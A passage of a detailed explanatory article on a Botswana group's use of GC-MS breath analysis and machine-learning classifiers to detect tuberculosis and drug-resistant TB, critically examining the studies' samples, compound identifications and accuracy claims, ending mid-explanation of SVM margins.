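# Diagnosing tuberculosis from breath with machine learning

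## Tuberculosis, its tests and the chemistry of breath

In July 2026, Physics World reported that physicists from Botswana and South Africa had used machine learning to detect tuberculosis from the chemicals in exhaled breath (*AI sniffs out tuberculosis in breath's chemical signature*). Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to categorize new ones, sorted 87 breath samples by whether they came from people with tuberculosis, people with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis or healthy volunteers, with 93% accuracy.

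### The disease

Tuberculosis (TB) is an infectious disease that most often affects the lungs. The bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* causes it and spreads through the air when people who are ill cough, sneeze or spit. About a quarter of the world's population has been infected at some time, according to the World Health Organization's *Global Health Observatory*, but most people who catch the bacterium never fall ill. The risk of disease is about 5% in the first two years after infection and much lower after that. Some people clear the bacteria. Others have latent TB, in which the immune system keeps the bacteria in check and the person feels well and does not infect anyone.

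In active TB, the bacteria multiply and damage the organ they live in. The usual symptoms are a long-lasting cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss. According to WHO's fact sheet *Tuberculosis* (2026), these can stay mild for many months, and some people with the disease have no symptoms but still spread it. People with HIV are 12 times more likely to fall ill than people without it. Skin and blood tests can detect the infection but cannot distinguish latent from active TB. A diagnostic breath test has to pick out active TB, and in a country where TB is common, some of the healthy people in any comparison group will probably have the latent infection.

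Standard treatment is a combination of antibiotics taken daily for four to six months. Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (MDR-TB) is TB that resists at least isoniazid and rifampicin, the two most effective of these drugs. Resistance emerges when patients stop treatment early or receive the wrong drugs, because the bacteria that tolerate the medicine survive and multiply. Those bacteria can then spread to other people, so a person can have MDR-TB without ever having taken a TB drug. The illness looks much the same to a doctor, but treating it requires other medicines that tend to cost more and have more side effects.

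According to WHO's newest global report, published in November 2026, 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it, including 137,000 people with HIV. An estimated 370,000 people developed rifampicin-resistant TB. This category is slightly broader than MDR-TB, and health agencies often count the two together because the most common rapid test checks only for rifampicin resistance. Only 42% of the 370,000 started treatment (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Treatment succeeds in about 70% of rifampicin-resistant cases, compared with 90% of cases that respond to the usual drugs.

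The burden is falling slowly. Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, reported 129 new cases per 100,000 people in 2025, a fall of 14% since 2015, when WHO's strategy had called for a fall of 50%. Thirty countries account for 88% of cases, and India alone for about a quarter. (WHO revises its past estimates with each report, so figures from different editions do not line up. The March 2026 fact sheet has 1.23 million deaths for 2024, and the November report has 1.18 million for the same year.)

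The gap between estimated and reported cases matters more to anyone designing a new test. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million people in 2025, or 79% of those who fell ill. The remaining 2.2 million or so include people who were diagnosed but not reported and people who were never diagnosed.

### Finding the bacterium in sputum

The main tests for TB of the lungs look for the bacterium in sputum, the mucus that a patient coughs up from deep in the airways.

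Smear microscopy is the oldest and cheapest tuberculosis test. A technician spreads sputum on a glass slide, applies a dye that mycobacteria retain after an acid wash, and looks for stained, rod-shaped bacteria under a microscope. The result can be ready the same day. But the method needs thousands of bacteria per millilitre of sputum to work reliably, so it misses many people with early disease. It also cannot detect drug resistance.

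Culture is far more sensitive. The laboratory puts the sputum in a nutrient medium and waits for living bacteria to grow. *M. tuberculosis* divides only about once a day, while many common bacteria divide several times an hour, so a positive result typically takes two weeks or more, and a laboratory may wait six to eight weeks before it calls a sample negative. Technicians can then grow the bacteria with each drug to see which drugs still work. Culture is the usual reference standard for TB, the test against which researchers judge new ones. Because culture misses some true cases, some studies use a composite standard that adds symptoms and chest X-rays to the laboratory result.

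Rapid molecular tests, of which the best known are Xpert MTB/RIF and its successor Xpert Ultra, detect the bacterium's DNA. A health worker loads treated sputum into a cartridge, and a machine breaks open the bacteria and copies a chosen stretch of their DNA until fluorescent probes can detect it. Mutations that make the bacterium resistant to rifampicin occur in the same stretch, so a single run can both find TB and flag likely drug resistance. The run takes less than two hours, but transport and queues add to that. WHO refers to results within 48 hours of taking the sample. A Cochrane review, *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra assay for pulmonary tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance* (2025), pooled 32 studies and found that Xpert Ultra detects about nine in ten of the cases that culture detects.

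A fast and accurate test already exists, and a breath test has to be judged against it. Supply is part of the difficulty. Only 59% of people newly diagnosed in 2025 had a rapid test as their first test. *每十万人有48例新发病例，中国结核病发病率不到全球一半* (吴, 2026), a Chinese news report on the WHO figures, adds that only nine of the 30 countries with the most TB say that more than half of their diagnostic sites have access to rapid testing. *New volatile organic compounds from the exhaled breath of active tuberculosis patients* (Mpolokang, Setlhare and colleagues, February 2025), an earlier paper from the same Botswana laboratory, lists cost and interruptions in the supply of cartridges among the reasons for looking beyond Xpert.

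The other difficulty is getting a usable sputum sample. Small children cannot cough up sputum on request and tend to swallow it, and what they do produce often contains few bacteria. Very ill patients may be too weak to cough it up. People with advanced HIV often have fewer bacteria in their sputum even when the disease is severe. Nurses can have a patient inhale a salty mist to loosen mucus, or draw swallowed sputum out of a child's stomach through a tube, but both procedures need equipment and trained staff, and the second is unpleasant.

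Breath testing is one way around this, and tongue swabs are a competing one. In 2026 WHO recommended tongue swabs as a sample for the first time, along with several molecular tests that run in or near an ordinary clinic. *New tests could slash SA's TB deaths by two-thirds* (Gibson, 2026) reported a projection, led by Leigh Johnson of the University of Cape Town, that clinic tests on tongue swabs or sputum could cut South Africa's TB deaths by as much as 67% over 15 years. Much of the older case for breath testing was based on sputum being the only other option, which is no longer quite true.

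### What breath carries

Exhaled air is mostly nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour. It also contains hundreds of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which are carbon-containing chemicals that evaporate easily. They are usually present at a few parts per billion or less. Breath also carries fine droplets, which can hold whole bacteria, DNA, fats and proteins. *Advanced Technologies for the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis Using Exhaled Breath Samples* (Adão‐Araújo, Ferreira and colleagues, January 2026), a review, separates tests of the droplets or of condensed breath from tests of the gas. The Botswana work concerns the gas.

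A VOC in a patient's breath can come from the bacterium, because mycobacteria release volatile substances as they grow. *Breath Tests in Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment that consistently found 130 VOCs in laboratory cultures of *M. tuberculosis*. These were mainly derivatives of benzene and naphthalene, and alkanes, which are simple chains of carbon and hydrogen. *The volatiles of pathogenic and nonpathogenic mycobacteria and related bacteria* cites reports that trained *Cricetomys* rats can tell the sputum of infected people from that of uninfected people. But sputum from an infected lung contains much besides bacteria, so the rats may be smelling substances the patient's body produces in response to the infection.

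The patient's own metabolism is the second big source of volatile compounds in breath. Blood passing through the lungs releases volatile substances from the whole body, which is why a drinker's breath smells of alcohol. Infection changes this mixture. Immune cells attack bacteria with reactive forms of oxygen, which also damage the fats in nearby cell membranes, and those fats break down into small hydrocarbons such as pentane. Such a compound may indicate illness but not TB specifically, since pneumonia and other inflammatory diseases set off the same reactions.

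Food, drink and medicines also leave traces in breath for hours. The medicines matter when most of the patients in a study are already on TB drugs. Smokers exhale benzene and toluene, and people breathe out part of what they have just inhaled, including traffic fumes, cleaning fluid and the air of a hospital ward. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in any of these respects, a classifier can learn that difference, which statisticians call a confounder, and appear to detect TB.

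To limit the problem, Mpolokang and colleagues collected breath early in the morning, before participants had eaten or taken medicine. *Profiles of Volatile Biomarkers Detect Tuberculosis from Skin* studied VOCs from skin and also sampled the room air. In South Africa, it analysed 262 room samples alongside samples from 89 TB patients and 90 people without TB. Toluene was one of the compounds that distinguished the two groups, both there and in India. Toluene is also in petrol and tobacco smoke, so this finding would be hard to interpret without the room samples.

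### One breath sample, from bag to spectrum

Most laboratory studies identify VOCs by gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS), which separates a mixture in a long heated tube and then identifies each part by the masses of its fragments. Mpolokang and colleagues' 2025 procedure shows how this works for one sample.

The participant pinches their nose and blows through a mouthpiece into a half-litre bag made of Tedlar, a plastic film. The team keeps the bag cold on the way to the laboratory and analyses the breath the same day. The VOCs are too dilute to measure directly, so a researcher inserts a thin coated fibre into the bag for several minutes while compounds stick to the coating. The researcher then moves the fibre to the inlet of the instrument, where heat releases the compounds.

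Helium carries the compounds into the column, a coiled tube 30 metres long and a quarter of a millimetre wide, with a thin film on its inner wall. Each compound repeatedly dissolves into the film and evaporates out of it, and moves forward only while it is in the gas. The oven around the column stays at 35 °C for five minutes, warms by 5 °C a minute to 250 °C and holds there for two minutes, for a total of 50 minutes. Light, volatile compounds spend little time in the film and come out early. Heavier ones stay mostly in the film until the oven is hotter. The time a compound takes to pass through the column is its retention time. In the skin study, acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) emerged after 3.34 minutes, toluene after 8.4 and the much larger hexyl butyrate after 18.8. Retention times depend on the column and heating programme, so a time measured in one laboratory is of little use in another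 without calibration.

The compounds leave the column and enter the mass spectrometer. There, a beam of electrons hits each molecule with enough energy (70 electronvolts) to knock out one of the molecule's electrons and usually break the molecule apart. The instrument sorts the charged pieces by their ratio of mass to charge and counts them. It does this 1.2 times a second, or about 3,600 times in a 50-minute run.

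Each of those counts is a mass spectrum, a bar chart of how many fragments had each mass at that moment. Adding up the bars in each spectrum and plotting the totals against time gives the chromatogram, a line with a peak wherever a compound left the column. The peak shows when the compound came out and roughly how much of it there was, and the spectrum recorded at that time shows what it probably was.

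Software compares each spectrum with a library of known ones and scores the match out of 100. Mpolokang and colleagues accepted scores of 80 or more. A match is only a probable identification, because some compounds break up in nearly the same way. Tridecane, a chain of 13 carbon atoms that recurs in TB breath studies, produces fragments at masses 43, 57, 71 and 85, and so does decane, which has ten carbons. Retention time easily separates those two, but it helps less with closely related compounds of similar size and shape. The surest check is to run the pure compound through the same instrument, which the team did for tridecane.

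The instrument also detects compounds that did not come from a person. Tedlar bags release compounds including phenol and acetic acid, and the column and fibre add traces of their own. The team therefore made blank runs and removed whatever appeared in them, along with the known bag compounds. This also removes any substance that both the bag and the patient release. Before these exclusions, a breath sample contained 825 compounds on average.

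A classifier works from features, which are measured numbers such as the height of the signal at one retention time, so researchers can give it the chromatogram without identifying any of the peaks. The advantage of GC-MS is that they can later identify the compounds the classifier used.

An electronic nose is faster and more portable but does not offer that possibility. It is an array of gas sensors, each of which reacts to many compounds, some more strongly than others. Breath passing over ten sensors produces ten response curves, which together form a pattern that a classifier can learn to associate with TB. The compounds cannot be identified from the pattern, because very different mixtures can produce similar responses. If the patients in a study came from a ward that used a certain disinfectant and the healthy volunteers did not, an electronic nose might separate the groups very well,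 and nobody could tell from its output that disinfectant was the reason. A GC-MS run would show a peak that a chemist might recognise. But clinics can use a small sensor box and cannot use a laboratory mass spectrometer, which helps to explain why eight of the 19 studies that Adão‐Araújo and colleagues reviewed tested electronic noses and only four used GC-MS or close variants.

### How researchers score a test

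Suppose 200 people with a cough take a breath test, and a culture then shows which of them have TB. The counts below are invented.

| | TB by culture | No TB by culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breath test positive | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Breath test negative | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, here (34 + 144) / 200, or 89%.

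Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it depends on how many people in the study have the disease. A test that called all 200 people healthy would miss every patient but still be right 160 times, an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy also counts a missed patient and a false alarm equally, although a missed patient may die or infect their household, while a false alarm may lead to nothing more than a second test. When a classifier sorts people into three groups, as the Botswana one did, accuracy is the share of samples it puts in the correct group, and does not show which groups the classifier confused.

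Most classifiers give each person a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the test counts as positive. In the example, lowering the cut-off might catch 38 of the 40 patients, a sensitivity of 95%, but raise the number of false alarms from 16 to 56, which would reduce specificity to 65%. Accuracy would drop to 71%, but a clinic that mainly wanted to avoid missing patients might still prefer the lower cut-off.

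The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Two tests with the same AUC can perform differently at the cut-off a clinic would use.

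These measures are meaningful only if they come from samples the classifier has not learned from. Researchers therefore divide their data into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back until training is finished. This is especially important with breath, because one GC-MS run can yield more than a thousand features and a study may have fewer than a hundred people. A classifier can then nearly always find some combination of features that splits the training set perfectly, even if researchers assigned the labels "TB" and "healthy" at random. A classifier trained on random labels would do no better than chance on new samples. For this reason, Adão‐Araújo and colleagues took their figures from the validation phase of each study wherever it had one. In small studies, where a separate test set might contain only a dozen people, researchers often use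 cross-validation instead. They divide the samples into, say, five parts, train the classifier on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test set.

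## What the Botswana researchers did and found

The 93% result comes from a group of physicists at the Botswana International University of Science and Technology in Palapye. George Chimowa, who leads the group, specialises in carbon nanomaterials and wants to turn them into a cheap breath sensor. The group has been using GC-MS to find out which compounds the sensor should detect. It published a study of candidate TB compounds in February 2025 and one of lung cancer in July 2025. The machine-learning study, with Atlang Mpolokang as first author, appeared in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*.

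### The machine-learning study

The team collected breath samples from people whose TB had no known multidrug resistance, people with MDR-TB and healthy volunteers. They analyzed the 87 samples with GC-MS, which produced 1,867 features, more than 20 times the number of samples.

Before analysing GC-MS data, laboratories usually use software to smooth the chromatogram, subtract the slowly drifting background and discard peaks below a chosen height. According to Physics World, the team skipped this filtering because it can erase faint peaks that might carry diagnostic information. Skipping it also leaves random noise in the data. Traces from the equipment and the sample bags may remain too, unless the team removed them as it had in 2025.

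The team then trained four kinds of classifier on the same data. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the signal at one retention time exceeds some value, and each result leads to another test or to a diagnosis. Trees are easy to read, but a few unusual samples can change which tests they use. A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees on random portions of the data and taking their most common diagnosis. The k-nearest neighbours method compares a new sample with all the stored ones and gives it the most common label among the few most similar, so it involves no real training. It also cannot ignore irrelevant features. Most of the 1,867 features here are probably irrelevant to TB, so two samples can look alike or different for reasons unrelated to disease.

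The fourth was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates groups by the boundary with the widest margin. Its linear form multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so many faint signals can each contribute a little. The linear version did best, with 93% accuracy across the three groups. Only the samples nearest the boundary determine where it goes, and Physics World attributes the SVM's success to this. Those samples have noise in their 1,867 features like all the others, so Physics World overstates the benefit when it says the classifier is completely isolated from noise.

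Physics World did not report how many people gave the 87 samples, how many samples came from each group or how the team divided them between training and testing. It also did not give the scores of the other three classifiers, so the linear SVM may have outperformed them by a lot or by only one sample.

It also gave no breakdown of the errors, which is probably the most important omission for a diagnostic test. If the 93% covers all 87 samples, the classifier got 81 right and six wrong. Mistaking ordinary TB for MDR-TB six times would be a fairly mild failure, since a patient with either result would go on to have a sputum test. Declaring six TB patients healthy would be much worse. The errors could also fall mostly in one group. About a quarter of the participants in the 2025 study had MDR-TB. If the same was true of the 87 samples, about 23 came from MDR-TB patients, and if all six errors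 were among those, the classifier recognised only 74% of them despite an overall accuracy of 93%.

### The signal between 10 and 30 minutes

The second finding, as reported by Physics World, is that the most diagnostic compounds left the chromatography column between 10 and 30 minutes into the run. These are medium-sized and large molecules, and include tridecane, decane and o-cymene, which the group had already linked to TB in 2025.

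If the team reused the 2025 heating programme, the oven was at 60 °C at the tenth minute and 160 °C at the thirtieth. The smallest and most volatile compounds would have come out before this window. They include pentane, as well as acetone and isoprene, which are abundant in everyone's breath. The heaviest compounds would have come out after it, along with some of the column's coating, which starts to break down as the oven gets hot.

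Stopping each run at 30 minutes instead of 50 would let one instrument test more people. The run would still need its first ten minutes, because the compounds take that long to travel through the column. In an eight-hour day, a laboratory could test 16 samples instead of nine, not counting the time the oven takes to cool between runs. Some of this gain would probably be lost, because the hot last part of a run also drives heavy compounds out of the column before the next sample goes in. A faster heating programme might save more time, but the peaks would overlap more.

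Physics World also mentions shorter data processing, but this matters less because a trained linear SVM takes a fraction of a second to process 1,867 numbers. The slow steps are collecting the breath, taking it to the laboratory and running it through the column.

It is hard to tell how firmly the window is established. Physics World describes the compounds in it as high-variance, meaning their levels differ a lot from sample to sample. But levels can differ for reasons other than TB, such as what people ate the night before. A direct check would be to train the classifier on the 20-minute window alone, to see whether it still reached 93%, and then on everything outside the window, to see whether it did worse. Physics World mentions neither comparison.

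Retention time does not apply directly to a sensor without a column, because all the compounds in the breath reach it together. The retention-time window could still help designers choose sensor materials, by showing roughly what size of molecule the materials should respond to. Designers could also put a short column in front of the sensors, so that compounds arrived in sequence and the device recorded only those in the useful range. This would add a heater, a gas supply and several minutes of waiting to a device that Chimowa wants to keep simple.

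### The 2025 study

The group's February 2025 paper describes the patients and the chemistry in much more detail. Mpolokang and colleagues recruited 41 people: 12 with ordinary TB, 11 with MDR-TB and 18 controls. Over three consecutive days they collected 80 breath samples, about two per person, and analysed each with the 50-minute GC-MS programme.

The participants were 17 to 79 years old, with an average age of 34 in the ordinary TB group and 32 in the MDR-TB group. The ordinary TB patients were outpatients at clinics in Palapye and Serowe, and the MDR-TB patients were in hospital isolation wards in Gaborone and Francistown.

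Sputum culture, Xpert MTB/RIF or both had confirmed TB in the first group. The MDR-TB group had only the Xpert test, so strictly speaking these 11 people had rifampicin-resistant TB. Most people with rifampicin resistance also have isoniazid resistance, so the MDR-TB label is probably right for most of them, but the researchers did not confirm it.

The 18 controls had no symptoms of TB, and the team did not test them for it. Some could have had active TB without symptoms or, more probably, latent infection. Mpolokang and colleagues acknowledge that latent infection is possible, but assume that latent bacteria affect the body's metabolism too little to change the breath. They offer no measurements to support this assumption. A skin or blood test for infection would have let them compare infected and uninfected controls.

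After the team removed contaminants, 1,397 features remained across all the samples. The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to see whether the three groups differed. PCA finds the weighted combination of features that varies most across the samples, then a second combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first two combinations reduce each sample's 1,397 numbers to two, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. Because PCA does not use the diagnoses, any separation between patients and controls on the chart cannot come from fitting to the diagnoses, as it might with a classifier.

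The ordinary TB samples clustered apart from the controls. The MDR-TB samples formed a second cluster that partly overlapped with the controls, and a few of them fell among the ordinary TB samples. The first two components accounted for 90% of the variation in the data. That is a very high share for 1,397 features and suggests that a few large peaks dominated the chart.

The MDR-TB patients' position on the chart is odd because they had the same disease as the ordinary TB patients, and most were probably ill enough to need hospital care, yet their breath looked more like that of healthy people. If the chart mainly showed the effect of TB, the two patient groups should lie close together, with the controls further away. Mpolokang and colleagues attribute the overlap to limited variation between MDR-TB patients and controls, which describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. Treatment might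 explain it if the hospital patients had already been taking effective drugs for some time, or the outpatients might have differed from everyone else in some way unrelated to TB.

This overlap is especially serious for a screening test because it could lead a clinic to send home people with drug-resistant TB. The 2026 classifier may have separated the overlapping groups, since an SVM can use small differences that the first two principal components leave out. A table of errors by group would show whether it did.

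### Eight candidate compounds

Mpolokang and colleagues identified eight compounds that contributed to the differences between the groups. They linked seven to TB and proposed the eighth as a marker of MDR-TB.

| Compound | Linked to | What the 2025 study found |
|---|---|---|
| Tridecane | TB | Highest in MDR-TB, lower in ordinary TB, lowest in controls |
| Decane | TB | Present in both groups of patients |
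| o-Cymene | TB | Present in 25% of ordinary TB and 27% of MDR-TB patients; new |
| 4-Methyloctane | TB | Also present in lung cancer |
| L-β-pinene | TB | Listed as a known candidate |
| 2-Butyl-1-octanol | TB | Listed as a known candidate |
| 4-Methyldodecane | TB | Listed as a known candidate |
| 1-Methyl-4-(1-propynyl)benzene | MDR-TB | Present in 45% of MDR-TB patients; new |

Mpolokang and colleagues mistakenly add the 25% and the 27% together and conclude that 52% of TB patients had o-cymene. Percentages of two separate groups can't be added this way. Three of the 12 patients in one group and three of the 11 in the other had the compound, so the correct figure is six of 23, or 26%. The researchers' main new marker for TB was therefore absent from the breath of about three-quarters of the TB patients.

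Finding o-cymene in six patients and no controls could be luck. If six of the 41 participants had o-cymene in their breath for some reason unrelated to TB, the chance that all six would be patients is about 2%. The result would be moderately good evidence for a compound that the researchers had picked out in advance. But they searched 1,397 features, and if all of those were as rare as o-cymene, about 30 would show the same pattern by luck.

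The paper is also inconsistent about the controls. In the results, Mpolokang and colleagues state that none of the eight compounds occurred in control participants, but in the discussion they report tridecane in all three groups, including a few controls. The second statement is more detailed and probably correct, which would leave at most seven compounds that only patients exhaled.

Tridecane is still the best supported of the eight in one respect, because its retention time matched that of the pure substance. The spectrum from a patient's breath scored 92.6 out of 100 against the library, and the pure substance scored 95.7. Tridecane's presence alone does not indicate TB, so its usefulness depends on how much a person exhales. The researchers suggest that it could track the progress of the disease, but they have no direct evidence for this. They followed nobody for longer than three days,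 and a higher level in MDR-TB patients does not show that the level rises as a person gets sicker.

The amounts are also fairly rough. The team measured them as areas under peaks, which depend partly on how much of the compound the fibre picked up. Mpolokang and colleagues say only that the fibre spent "several minutes" in the bag. If that time varied between samples, the areas would vary too.

The researchers acknowledge that 4-methyloctane is a weak marker for TB. An earlier study had found it in children with TB, whose average age was six, and the Botswana team found it in adults. But it also occurs in people with asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the airways, usually from smoking) and lung cancer. Its average peak was 2.2 times as large in the team's lung cancer patients as in its TB patients. The researchers conclude that no single compound can diagnose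 TB and that a test should use the whole profile. This is reasonable, and the 2026 classifier follows from it. But a profile can still fail to distinguish TB from other lung diseases if most of its compounds change with lung disease in general.

It is doubtful that o-cymene is a new marker. Phillips and colleagues had earlier found a cymene in cultures of *M. tuberculosis*, and the three forms (isomers) of cymene are very similar. Each is a benzene ring with a methyl group and a branched three-carbon group attached, and they differ only in how far apart the two groups sit on the ring. The groups are neighbours in o-cymene and on opposite sides in p-cymene, and m-cymene is the form in between. Mpolokang and colleagues call the earlier compound m-cymene, but the chemical name they give for it, with the groups at positions 1 and 4, is that of p-cymene.

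The three forms of cymene break into almost the same fragments, so a mass spectrum cannot reliably distinguish them. The breath compound scored 89 out of 100 as o-cymene, and p-cymene would probably have scored nearly as well. Retention time can separate the two if a laboratory also runs both pure substances, but the team reports doing this only for tridecane. The "new" compound may therefore be p-cymene, which was already known from cultures. That would slightly strengthen its link to the bacterium, but p-cymene is also common in thyme, cumin and other plants, and so in food.

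A similar problem affects L-β-pinene. Mpolokang and colleagues count it among the compounds that others had already reported, but the nearest entry in their own list of earlier findings is 2-pinene (α-pinene), a different isomer. Both isomers are common in plant oils and scented cleaning products.

### The proposed marker of drug resistance

The compound 1-methyl-4-(1-propynyl)benzene appeared in the breath of five of the 11 MDR-TB patients (45%) and in nobody else's. Telling drug-resistant from ordinary TB by breath could get patients onto the right medicines sooner. Mpolokang and colleagues believe they are the first to show that breath can be used to make this distinction.

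Used alone as a test, the compound would have missed six of the 11 participants with MDR-TB. Chance is a less plausible explanation here than it was for o-cymene. If five of the 41 participants had the compound at random, the chance that all five would be in the MDR-TB group is about 1 in 1,600. But this was the best of 1,397 compounds, which makes the result much less impressive than if only one had been tested. Even if the pattern isn't due to chance, resistance may not be the cause, because the MDR-TB participants were also the only ones living in isolation wards.

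The identification is weaker than for the other new compound. The spectrum scored 83.2 against the library, not far above the team's minimum of 80. Several other substances have the same formula, ten carbon and ten hydrogen atoms, and break into similar fragments. These include the methylindenes, which occur in smoke from tobacco and other burning material. Analyzing the pure compound would help identify what the five patients exhaled.

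Mpolokang and colleagues also suggest an explanation: as the bacterium becomes resistant, mutations alter its metabolism so that it converts o-cymene into the new compound. This would not be simple, because the bacterium would have to remove four hydrogen atoms, turn a branched side chain into a straight one with a triple bond, and move that chain to the other side of the ring. The researchers' drawing of the reaction leaves out the last step, so it shows a different compound from the one the library search identified. They name no enzyme that could make any of these changes, and say the idea needs further investigation.

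If resistant bacteria used up o-cymene, MDR-TB patients should exhale it less often than other TB patients, but the researchers found it in 27% of MDR-TB patients and 25% of the others. Rifampicin resistance usually comes from a small change in the enzyme that copies the bacterium's DNA into RNA, which has no obvious connection with benzene compounds such as o-cymene. Isoniazid resistance may affect metabolism more. The researchers cite an experiment by Loots, who found more tridecane in cultures of isoniazid-resistant bacteria, and this fits their own finding that tridecane was highest in MDR-TB. But their patients' Xpert tests did not cover isoniazid resistance, so the comparison is uncertain.

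A marker could work even if no one knows where it comes from. Researchers would first have to find it again in other MDR-TB patients, preferably including some who live at home, and confirm that it is absent in hospitalized patients with ordinary TB.

### Whether the two TB studies share patients

The 2026 study again separated the three groups and again pointed to tridecane, decane and o-cymene, but it confirms the 2025 study only if the two studies used breath from different people.

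The machine-learning study may have reused the 2025 paper's samples and added seven. The groups are the same, and the 2025 paper had 80 samples while the machine-learning study had 87. When the 2025 paper came out, Mpolokang and colleagues said they were still using its data for unpublished work, which could be the machine-learning study. That study had more features (1,867 against 1,397), but this does not count against reuse, because leaving out the usual filtering would by itself increase the number.

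None of this proves an overlap, because the team may have used the old data for the lung cancer study and collected new breath samples for the classifier. Physics World does not report where the 87 samples came from. If the team took the same number of samples per person as before, the 87 came from about 45 people.

The two studies are best treated as one body of evidence until it is clear whether they used the same breath samples. If the team trained the classifier on the samples in which they had earlier found the eight compounds, some of those compounds would be expected to appear again in the most informative part of the chromatogram. The 2026 study would still add a measure of how often a classifier could assign a sample correctly, since the 2025 study showed clusters on a chart but did not measure this.

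### TB against lung cancer

A person who comes to a clinic with a long-lasting cough may have TB or another lung disease, so healthy volunteers are an easy comparison group for TB patients. The group's only published comparison of TB with another disease is in *Determination of lung cancer exhaled breath biomarkers using machine learning* (Setlhare, Mpolokang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed breath from lung cancer patients, TB patients and people without symptoms. The researchers used statistical methods to exclude compounds that might reflect confounders, and kept ten as possible markers of lung cancer.

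They then compared several classifiers. The best was partial least squares discriminant analysis, which resembles PCA but finds the combinations of features that vary with the diagnosis instead of those that vary most overall. It separated lung cancer patients from controls with a sensitivity of 82% and an accuracy of 80%. Its precision, the share of positive results that are correct, was 90%.

If these figures all come from the same set of samples, about three-quarters of the samples must have been from cancer patients, because no other mix gives an accuracy as low as 80% alongside the other two numbers. The specificity must then have been only about 75%, so roughly one control in four got a false cancer result. A set of just 15 samples would produce exactly these scores if 11 came from cancer patients, of which the classifier detected nine, and four came from controls, of which it misclassified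 one. Labelling every sample as cancer would have been right for 11 of those 15, or 73%.

When Setlhare and colleagues added the TB data, the classifier distinguished lung cancer from TB with 88% accuracy, sensitivity and precision, which was better than its result against healthy people. This suggests that the breath of TB patients differs from that of people with another serious lung disease, which a useful TB test would require.

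Other differences between the patients may partly explain the result. Lung cancer mostly affects older people, many of whom have smoked for decades, while the TB patients in the group's earlier study were 34 on average. Setlhare and colleagues tried to remove such influences, but this is difficult when the two groups barely overlap in age. The classifier also started from compounds chosen as markers of lung cancer, and it only had to distinguish TB from that one disease. A clinic would more often need to distinguish TB from pneumonia, bronchitis or lasting damage from an earlier bout of TB, and the group has not published a comparison with any of these.

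### The planned sensor

The group plans to develop gas sensors rather than put mass spectrometers in clinics. Its funder is the African Research Initiative for Scientific Excellence (ARISE), a programme that the African Academy of Sciences runs with European Union money. According to ARISE's *Dr. George Chimowa*, the project aims to develop carbon-based nanomaterials that work as resistive gas sensors. When molecules from the breath stick to such a material, its electrical resistance changes, and a simple circuit can measure the change. Nanomaterials have a very large surface for their weight, which gives the molecules more places to stick and should make the sensor more sensitive.

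The team has built an automated station for testing sensor materials against known gases, for less than a fifth of the price of a commercial one. The team also has a reaction chamber for growing the nanomaterials. It has not yet published results from a sensor tested on TB patients.

ARISE says the compounds the group found are unique to TB and MDR-TB, and expects them to make it possible to design suitable devices. The group's own data are less encouraging, because some controls exhaled tridecane and lung cancer patients exhale 4-methyloctane. *Revolutionising Disease Diagnosis in Africa*, an ARISE article based on an interview with Chimowa, presents detecting resistant TB from breath only as a possibility that clinical trials would have to confirm.

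The 93% accuracy will not carry over to such a device. The SVM was trained on 1,867 features that a chromatograph had spread out over time, while a sensor array might provide a few dozen, so the team would have to train a new classifier on new breath samples. The sensors would also have to detect a few parts per billion of a hydrocarbon in air saturated with water vapour, and moisture changes the resistance of many carbon materials. The GC-MS work can give the designers a list of target compounds, whose value depends on how many of the eight are really signs of TB.

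## What 93% accuracy on 87 samples can show

### How a linear SVM draws its boundary

The four classifiers in the Botswana comparison all use the same kind of table, with a row for each breath sample and a column for each feature. They differ in how they divide the rows into groups, which is easier to see with two features than with 1,867. The table below shows invented peak heights at two retention times for six people, and the score a linear SVM would give each person.

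| Person | Group | Peak A | Peak B | SVM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TB | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | TB | 7 | 4 | 1.40 |
| 3 | TB | 6 | 7 | 1.80 |
| 4 | Healthy | 1 | 2 | −1.00 |
| 5 | Healthy | 2 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 6 | Healthy | 0 | 1 | −1.56 |

Suppose a new patient's breath sample has a height of 4 for peak A and 3 for peak B. A decision tree might split the table at 3.5 for peak A, halfway between the highest healthy value and the lowest TB value. The patient's value is above 3.5, so the tree would diagnose TB. A random forest would take a vote among hundreds of such trees, some of which would split on peak B. The k-nearest neighbours method, set to compare three neighbours, would select persons 1, 2 and 4 as the most similar. Two of them have TB, so it would also diagnose TB.

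A linear SVM calculates a score:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of a sample's features, w is a list of weights (one for each feature), w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and b is a constant. A positive score means TB and a negative one means healthy, so the boundary between them is w·x + b = 0. This boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface, when there are 1,867.

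Many lines would separate these six people, and the SVM uses the one with the widest empty strip around it. By convention, w and b are scaled so that the nearest samples score 1 and −1. The width of the strip, called the margin, is then 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The SVM therefore finds the smallest ‖w‖ for which every TB sample scores at least 1 and every healthy sample scores −1 or less.

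In the example, the closest TB and healthy samples are persons 1 and 4, who are 5 units apart. The best line crosses the gap between them halfway and at a right angle:

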